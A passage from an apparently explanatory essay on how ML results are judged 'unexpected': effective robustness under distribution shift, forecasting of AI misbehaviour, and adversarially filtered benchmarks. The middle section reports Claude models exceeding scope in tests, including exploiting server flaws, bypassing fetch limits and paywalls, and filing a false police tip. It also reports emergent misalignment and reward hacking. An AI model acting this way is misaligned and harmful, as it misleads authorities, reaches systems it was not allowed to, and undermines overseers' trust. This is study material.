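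More training data improved predictions only for materials inside the region the training data covered. For hydrogen compounds, most of which lay outside it, the error grew fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials. The 2025 journal version concludes that most out-of-distribution tests of this kind measure interpolation and exaggerate the benefits of scale.

The covered region depends on how the model represents a material, much as emergence depended for Hempel and Oppenheim on the admissible attributes of the parts. If each element is a separate symbol, the model has no basis for inferring anything about an element absent from its training data, but that element may lie between ones in the data when the representation includes properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table. The cutoff works as a tolerance, though an imperfect one, since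 some materials inside the region still have large errors.

### Accuracy on the line

Even with an agreed OOD test, a model's raw score on it does not show how well the model generalizes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on the ID test and 75% on the OOD test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second scores slightly higher on the OOD test, but it drops 14 points from its ID score, while the first drops 5. Part of the second model's OOD score reflects that it is a better classifier.

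They therefore define effective robustness as the OOD accuracy beyond what a baseline predicts from ID accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

Here f is the model and β the baseline, which they fitted to 78 ImageNet models trained without any special measures for robustness. The fit is a straight line between log-odds:

β(x) = σ(w·logit(x) + b)

Here logit(x) means ln(x/(1 − x)), the log-odds of a right answer, not the raw token score from the hinted law. The function σ turns log-odds back into an accuracy, and w and b come from the fit. The transformation keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, and the points lie closer to a line than they do without it.

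In a hypothetical case, a model scores 75% on the ID test, which is odds of 3 to 1, and 70% on the OOD test. If w is 1, the baseline multiplies the ID odds by e^b. When b is −0.52, that factor is 0.59, so the predicted odds are about 1.8 to 1 and the predicted accuracy is 64%. The model's effective robustness, ρ, is therefore 6 points. Some years later, researchers refit the line to newer models and get b = −0.30. The factor is now 0.74 and the predicted accuracy is 69%, so ρ falls to 1 point, although the model, the two tests and its scores on them haven't changed. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, count anything above 1 point as high, so the model has gone from a rare exception to a borderline case.

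Taori and colleagues describe a large ρ as robustness "beyond what we can currently achieve with standard models". So if a method that produces a large ρ becomes standard practice and its models enter the baseline, its ρ shrinks.

The baseline can be very accurate. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained over 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, with accuracy on a later test set collected in the same way. A line fitted to the results of 1,060 models had an R² of 0.995. Longer training, more data from the same source or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

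Other shifts have no such line. Miller and colleagues also tested models that look for tumours in tissue images, using slides from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) examined 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets with over 31,000 networks and found a clear line on only some pairs. On others, networks with nearly the same ID accuracy varied widely in OOD accuracy, all failed the OOD test, or showed no pattern. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (2025) also found that a strong correlation is not guaranteed for every kind of OOD test. Where the spread is this wide, roughly half the models lie well above any fitted line, so a large ρ is unremarkable.

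On some datasets, different groups of models follow different trend lines. Miller and colleagues found that, on wildlife camera photographs, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photographs. Anyone calculating ρ therefore has to choose which group's line to use as the baseline.

### The case for adjusting

The main defence of effective robustness is that ID accuracy is a confounder. Without the adjustment, any method that makes a model better overall seems to make it more robust. Taori and colleagues found that many published robustness improvements could be explained this way, and that changing a network's architecture improved OOD accuracy little beyond what its ID accuracy predicted. Wenzel and colleagues found the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy to be less general than others had thought, but their results still support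 the choice of predictor, because ordinary accuracy predicted OOD accuracy better than the other measures they took on ID data.

The adjustment doesn't identify which model will do best on the OOD test, though. Taori and colleagues evaluated models trained to resist deliberate tampering with pictures. On a test of small changes between video frames, these models had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but their OOD accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of the same networks without this training. Their accuracy on the unshifted frames had also fallen, which lowered their predicted OOD accuracy by even more. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy from the original model, and ask for both ρ and relative robustness to be positive.

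Andreassen and colleagues observed the opposite when they fine-tuned models trained on very large image collections on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Partway through fine-tuning, ρ peaked and then gradually declined, on some tests to zero, while both ID and OOD accuracy were still rising. Stopping at the highest ρ would therefore have produced a model with lower ID and OOD accuracy.

At the peak, the models were farthest from the line and also made very different predictions from standard models. They correctly classified 10% of the pictures that every other model in the comparison got wrong. Here the residual led the researchers to a difference they could describe by listing the pictures.

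### Models trained on different data

Much of the excitement about CLIP came from its large effective robustness, which researchers had measured with ImageNet as the in-distribution (ID) test. But most CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when the ID test matches the training data of only some of the models.

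They first compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs. The OOD test was ImageNet-V2, a newer set of pictures collected the same way as ImageNet. When ImageNet was the ID test, the YFCC models seemed more robust, because they mostly had higher OOD accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ID accuracy. The researchers then built an ID test from YFCC pictures, labelled automatically from their captions, and found that the ImageNet models now mostly had higher OOD accuracy for the same ID accuracy.

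The reversal occurs because a model tends to score lower on an ID test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a lower OOD accuracy, so the same measured OOD accuracy leaves a larger residual.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, x and y:

β(x, y) = σ(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b)

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line. To fit it, they trained models on each dataset, on parts of each, and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the comparison with LAION in place of YFCC and added three OOD tests: ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R (artistic renditions), and ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions). The table gives average effective robustness over the four tests.

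| Models | In the fit? | ρ with ImageNet as the only ID test | ρ with two ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, compared with YFCC | Yes | −1.57 points | 0.07 points |
| YFCC | Yes | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| ImageNet, compared with LAION | Yes | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |
| LAION | Yes | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | No | 22.59 points | 1.30 points |
| SLIP, trained on YFCC | No | 10.56 points | 3.19 points |
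| WiSE-FT, from LAION models | No | 8.29 points | 4.68 points |

The 11-point gap between LAION and ImageNet models disappeared. The plane also fitted far better than the line. For the LAION comparison on ImageNet-R, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average error fell from 9.2 points to 1.3. Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models used without fine-tuning are no more robust than standard classifiers.

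That conclusion may be too strong. A model's two ID accuracies largely indicate which dataset it trained on, since each group does relatively well on its own test. If training on LAION made models more robust, the plane's predicted accuracy could already include part of that benefit. The OpenCLIP result is a useful check because those models were not used to fit the plane, but they also trained on LAION, so it can't rule this out.

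Some residuals remained. OpenCLIP was still 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8 above the line. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after fine-tuning, was still 10.2 points above the plane on ImageNet-Sketch. The researchers draw no firm conclusion about WiSE-FT or SLIP, which adds a second training objective to CLIP's, because it is unclear how either method affects the effective training distribution. Their approach also requires full knowledge of every model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to models whose developers keep the data private.

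A similar mismatch affects an earlier result on language models. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022), Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other sets with sources such as news reports and medical articles. Models fine-tuned on all of SQuAD's training questions fell on roughly one line, whatever their architecture. Models that answered without fine-tuning, with or without a few solved examples in the prompt, lay well above the line.

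The best model given solved examples did about as well as the best fine-tuned model on the 15 other sets, but over 10 points worse on SQuAD. Its higher ρ therefore came from its lower SQuAD score. One can call this robustness, since its accuracy varies less across sources, or argue, following Shi and colleagues, that SQuAD was never in distribution for a model that did not train on it. Someone who only wants accurate answers about unfamiliar documents has no reason to prefer either model.

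### One model above one line

Mismatched training data can't explain every large ρ. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues built a classifier from a diffusion model, which learns to generate pictures by removing noise. To classify a picture, they repeatedly added noise to it, had the model predict the noise under each possible class label, and chose the label with the smallest average error over 250 tries per label. The model had trained only on ImageNet, as had the baseline classifiers.

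On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an earlier network had misclassified, the diffusion classifier scored 20% or 30% depending on picture resolution, which was 15 to 25 points above the baseline. On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet it had no effective robustness. Even on ImageNet-A, the size of the lead depends on which model the classifier is compared with. At the lower resolution, it scored 77.5% on ImageNet and 20.0% on ImageNet-A. A standard ResNet-type network with 77.7% on ImageNet scored 4.7% on ImageNet-A, 15 points lower than the classifier, while a transformer with 77.9% scored 11.9%, 8 points lower.

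The researchers suggest that the diffusion classifier may make different mistakes from the network used to select the pictures, which was also a ResNet. In that case, much of its ρ on ImageNet-A would come from how people chose the test pictures, and the ResNet might do better on photographs chosen because the diffusion classifier had misclassified them.

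## Unexpected behaviour and whose expectations it breaks

Effective robustness compares a model with a fitted line that other researchers can recalculate. When people call a model's behaviour unexpected, the predictor is usually a person or team who usually hasn't written the prediction down. The information set is whatever they had read or tried, and the tolerance is how surprised they felt. Two engineers may have expected a new model to deceive its users at different rates, and after the release neither can show how far the result was from what they had expected.

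### Unexpected, unintended and prohibited

An action is unexpected if it departs from a forecast, unintended if it goes against the developer's aims, and prohibited if it breaks a rule that applied at the time. These labels often apply to the same action, but a model can also surprise its developers by doing what they had hoped for, or break a rule as often as everyone predicted.

A behaviour can become expected as forecasters learn, yet remain unintended or against the rules. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took "unsanctioned" actions, meaning ones beyond the intended scope of the evaluation, which affected real people and organizations. Someone who had expected no such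 runs would have been surprised. But anyone who knows the count and repeats the test under the same conditions should expect about nine more in the next 43 runs. Those nine would be unsurprising but just as far outside the scope of the test. A developer can change what counts as unintended or against the rules by deciding to revise its aims or rules, but better forecasting doesn't change it.

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, shows how to classify misbehaviour without a forecast. It sorts the cases into four categories by what Claude did:

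- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shortening services to get around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

A fifth case of any of these would belong in the same category even if Anthropic had predicted exactly when it would happen. But the classification still depends on what the developer wanted, and applying the words "should not have" in the second category requires judgement. If nobody wrote down what the developer wanted, it is about as hard to check as an unrecorded forecast.

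Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an incident in the form category. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it filled in a tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The tip was unintended, and whether it was prohibited depends on whether a false lead in a homicide case counts as destructive. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some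 of the failures, but notes that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment is the best-known surprise of this kind. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

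Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions for each subject, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

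How often such models misbehave depends on the metric and the training. In a common procedure, an AI judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, applied these cutoffs to models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual preferences. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Another team had found 4.0% after training on misaligned code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which used other models and 168 prompts from outside the training domains, reports rates of 26.8% after narrow training on medicine, 34.5% on finance and 27.3% on sports.

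A reader's expectations for the next model will depend on which studies they know. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models lack the capacity for it. But Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned on all three datasets, even those whose earlier training had made them better behaved. Differences in training length may explain part of the disagreement. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learn the narrow task first, and that stopping early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

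### From explanation to forecast

Wang and colleagues attribute the surprise to how people describe the training task and its result. The task is called "producing insecure code" and the result "being generally evil", and the first description gives no reason to expect the second. To find a better description, the researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to speech by morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

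Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, some of them villains. Amplifying a villain makes bad code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss on the narrow training data, but it also makes the villain's other habits more likely. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones nearly back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

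An internal feature can also show signs of misalignment before a test does. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Their scores rose above zero only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A team that watched the feature would have had reason to expect this rise, unlike one that watched only the test scores. Researchers can also extract internal directions of this kind from a plain description of a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls them persona vectors and lists screening training data among their uses.

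Predicting the effect before any training is harder. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal activity over the training examples, multiply the average by a constant, and add the result to the model's activity while it answers test questions, before it has been trained on those examples. They tried this on data that looks harmless but shifts a model's preferences. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named each item as its favourite animal, leader or place.

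| Item | Before training | After training | Forecast | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | 4.2 points |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | −1.8 points |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | 76.4 points |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | −79.6 points |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the first two results are expected and the last two are not. For New York, the forecast got the direction wrong. The comparison may also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers tried a range of constants and reported the best result. They call all these behaviours "unintended", but stress that neither people nor leading language models can predict them by reading the data. If this unpredictability were part of the definition, a successful forecasting method would leave no behaviours in the category.

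*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. For each question, a forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. The researchers scored forecasters on the five strongest models and on datasets held out from the forecasters' training. Their main measure was the chance that a forecaster rates a case where the failure appeared above one where it did not, which is 0.5 for guessing.

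Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly, and models asked about their own future behaviour scored 0.45. A system in which one model inspects the data and a simple statistical formula combines its ratings with past frequencies scored 0.80, which is well above chance but far from reliable. Failures appeared in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering 22% would have given a Brier score of about 0.17, compared with the system's 0.13. Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When they used the forecasts to clean up training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

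How well "emergent" fits a case, in the sense of "unpredicted", now depends on the forecaster. Researchers have meanwhile stopped defining the term that way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes, on prompts and in content outside the training domain, and that is not just a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues count a failure as "emerged" if it increases significantly and by more than harmless fine-tuning would increase it. Both definitions subtract the same model's measured rate before training, not a predicted rate, so a researcher who could predict every case would still find just as many. The word "emergent" remains in the name, but readers who take it to mean "unpredictable" will be misled.

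### Behaviour too rare for a test

Some behaviour is unexpected only because the test was too small to reveal it. If a model does something once in 100,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of showing it, but it will happen about 10,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion daily queries.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such risks from tests in which the behaviour never occurs. A query that gets a safe answer may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one, and the researchers call this its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query, or, for one particular harmful answer, read it directly from the model's token probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Their law is

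−ln Q(n) = K·n^(−d)

where K and d come from a fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Hu and colleagues' law for pass rates had the same form, with model size in place of n. Here the justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and the researchers assume one of them, the Gumbel, for a rescaled version of the elicitation probability.

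Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the values in the first two rows of the table. Between those rows, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the law, it falls by a third again with every further tenfold increase in n.

| Queries this risky or riskier | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
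| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

If the law holds for the whole tail, the behaviour will occur about 1.3 times per million queries. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 queries has roughly a 0.1% chance of showing it. Over a million queries the chance is about 74%, and over ten million the behaviour is nearly certain to appear. About nine tenths of the risk comes from queries riskier than the 1-in-1,000 level, and a 1,000-query test would contain about one of these.

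Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They compared the method with a simpler predictor that fits a bell curve to all the rescaled probabilities instead of only the extreme ones. In forecasting the share of queries likely to produce a telling keyword, the extreme-value method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A developer who relied on the bell curve could be surprised by failures that the extreme-value method had forecast from the same test.

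The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and the forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test. Real users change their habits, and attackers adapt to the model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results.

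Across three releases, the researchers' forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way it is scored. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Fixing the simulation would make the calculator hacking expected, but OpenAI would still not want it.

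A much simpler predictor, which assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's, did about as well overall. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. Its advantage was in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and it was closer in 8 of these.

An event's rate also depends on the set of cases it is measured against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found only the same four cases, or one in 120 million. All four happened in tests from one partner, where a misconfiguration had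 connected the models to the open internet although they had been told they had no access to it. The lower rate would greatly understate the risk in another badly configured test.

### Remembered and recorded expectations

When nobody records a forecast, people have to reconstruct it later, and they do this badly. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students were later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias makes past surprises look smaller than they were. A team may also overstate its surprise to draw attention to a result or to excuse having missed it.

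Hindsight bias probably makes emergent misalignment seem more predictable than it was. Once someone has heard the explanation about villains, it can seem natural that training on bad code would produce a generally bad character. The results in *Alignment Forecasting* suggest that this feeling is a poor guide to how predictable such failures are. The training data of the language models tested presumably included descriptions of emergent misalignment, but most of the models did little better than guessing at which datasets would cause which failures.

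Recorded forecasts don't rely on memory, but they may not settle how surprising a result was. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

A solution within a year of the forecast would give the median expert a Brier score of 0.16 on the question as asked, against 0.25 for someone who said 50%. But if the 60% came from a constant yearly chance over 15 years, that chance was about 6%, so success in the first year would be a considerable surprise. An expert who expected faster progress later would have given the first year even less. The size of the surprise depends on how the expert spread the probability over the years, which a single probability for 2040 doesn't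 specify.

Whether a result is unexpected also depends on the expert. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. The great majority of the forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The same result can therefore be unexpected to the median expert, expected by a sizeable minority of the panel, and later than AI company leaders expected.

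*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) presents the panel's eighth round, the first to repeat a question from the opening round in summer 2025. The round surveyed experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and also covered near-term progress on METR's time horizons. Because the panel answered the same question twice, the outcome will have two residuals, one relative to the 2025 forecast and one relative to the forecast made a year later. If the panel has moved towards the eventual outcome, the result will be more surprising relative to the older forecast than to the newer one.

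## Difficulty defined by what current models get wrong

Test builders call a question "hard for AI" when an AI model's answer differs from the correct one. The model's answer is the prediction, whereas in expert forecasts people predict AI progress. The information set is whatever the model learned in training, plus any tools or notes it may use, and the tolerance is how often it must fail for the question to count as hard. A new model can change which questions are hard without anyone rewording them.

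### How adversarial filtering works

Benchmark builders often use adversarial filtering to find questions that current models get wrong. They write or collect candidate questions, run one or more reference models on them, discard the ones the models answer correctly, and publish the rest as a hard test.

A model may miss a question because it can't answer it or because it was unlucky on that attempt. Suppose a model has an independent 70% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 equally difficult questions. The benchmark's builders discard the questions it gets right and publish the 300 or so it misses. On a second attempt, it scores about 70% on the published questions, because they are no harder than the discarded ones. If the model instead always gets 700 questions right and always misses the other 300, its first score is about the same, but it scores 0% on the published questions.

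In general, if the model's chance on question i is pᵢ, the question survives one attempt with probability 1 − pᵢ, and the expected score on a fresh attempt is about

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ)

| The model's chances on the 1,000 questions | First run | Questions kept | Second run, on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on all of them | 70% | 300 | 70% |
| 100% on 600, 50% on 200, 0% on 200 | 70% | 300 | 17% |
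| 100% on 700, 0% on 300 | 70% | 300 | 0% |

Builders can remove most of the luck by repeating the attempts and keeping only the questions missed every time. With four attempts, this rule would keep only about 8 questions in the top row, whereas keeping every question missed at least once would leave about 760.

### Tests filtered against one model

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA* to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them several times on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on GPT-3, and these serve as a rough control group.

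Lin and colleagues rated the truth of each answer from 0 to 1. They published averages for the whole test and for the unfiltered questions, and the last column of the table is derived from those two averages.

| Model | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered | 437 filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.35 billion parameters | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (the reference model) | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
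| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The largest GPT-3 and GPT-J, an open model from another developer, score almost the same on the unfiltered questions, but GPT-3 scores 0.09 lower on the filtered ones. The filter also affected the test's best-known result, that larger models are less truthful. From 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's truthfulness falls on the full test but rises slightly on the unfiltered questions. The broader trend doesn't depend on the filter, since the smallest GPT-3 is still the most truthful of the three, and GPT-J also does worse than the smaller models in its family.

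Wei and colleagues' 2022 emergence plots include a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions were filtered against GPT-3. No GPT-3 model beat chance on it, while the largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, beat chance by more than 20%. The filter does not clearly explain this difference, because the smaller Gopher models were also at chance, although nobody had filtered the questions against them. The training data also differed, since Gopher's developers had selected more heavily for scientific sources.

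To check whether the questions were hard only because of odd phrasing, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. This supports their view that most of the failures are false statements that models learned from human text. One can describe that weakness without mentioning GPT-3's score, so the filter was partly a way of finding examples of it.

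A fixed image classifier gives the same answer to the same picture every time, so luck plays no part when it is the reference. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduces ImageNet-A, a dataset built by deleting pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, either classified correctly or gave more than 15% confidence in the right class. This left 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs. The networks used as the filter score 0% by construction, but a newly trained ResNet-50 scored only 2.17%, so most of the errors were not specific to one set of weights.

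Taori and colleagues plotted ImageNet-A scores against ordinary ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. They attribute most of the bend to the filter used to build the test, and had to define effective robustness separately on each side of it. Someone who didn't know about the filter could easily take the bend as evidence of an ability that emerges in models slightly better than ResNet-50.

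### Wrong answer keys

A filter that keeps only the questions a reference model gets wrong can't distinguish the model's mistakes from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 200 of 10,000 candidate questions have a wrong answer in the key, and the reference model never gives that wrong answer. If the model gets 90% of the other questions right, it misses 980 of them, and 17% of the published test has a wrong key. If it gets 98% right, it misses only 196, and about half of the published test has a wrong key. A stronger reference model therefore produces a test with a higher proportion of wrong keys, unless people check the questions that pass the filter.

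*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) accepted expert questions only if leading models failed them. The paper cites an estimate by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports a systematic check of the exam, one stage of which confirmed 668 items as correct. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, so part of the original exam's difficulty came from errors in its answer key. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, replaced the exam in its index with a refined version of 1,000 questions.

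### Simple questions that some model missed

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, filtered questions that people typically answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A question qualified if any of five reference models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This rule is lenient, because even if every model had a 95% chance of answering correctly on each try, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in the 20 tries. Each question also needed "shock value", meaning that it would seem absurd for a leading model to fail it, so people's expectations of AI acted as a second predictor.

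The finished exam has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four similar questions. Five models that had served as references at some stage scored between 60% and 84.5% on a single try. Scores this high are unsurprising, since a question could qualify because one model got it wrong once. The five best of 18 newer models scored 96% to 98%.

Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency, which requires a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The five best models averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4% on consistency and 97.8% on single tries. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions; if they had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978^16). It got 97.5% of the questions right on all four tries and about 2% wrong on all four. Filtering the exam again with Astra as the reference would leave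 about a dozen questions, and Astra would probably miss nearly all of them on a retry. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the original references, gave a mix of right and wrong answers on about 30% of the questions, so a retry would turn many of its misses into correct answers.

Selection had the opposite effect on the human scores, raising them. Four people tried one question from each candidate family, and the researchers kept only families where at least three of them succeeded. Individual accuracy was 80.3% before selection and 90.8% on the final set. New participants would probably score below 90.8%, because that figure partly reflects good luck. Even 90.8% is lower than the best models' single-try scores, so these questions are no longer harder for the best models than for people working without tools.

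Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the questions to expose blind spots. The failure rates can't be read as rates for everyday questions.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the ARC-AGI puzzles as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In the first two versions, a test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The builders apply the "easy for humans, hard for AI" standard to a whole version and replace that version when AI systems catch up.

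*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the 2019 benchmark ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, when a competition winner reached 55.5%. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) introduced a successor with fewer tasks that a program could solve by near-trivial means. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score was 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in December 2026. The tasks also take people longer, with an average of about 30 seconds in the first version and about 300 seconds in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

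ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Its score compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number taken by people new to the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score for a leading model as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

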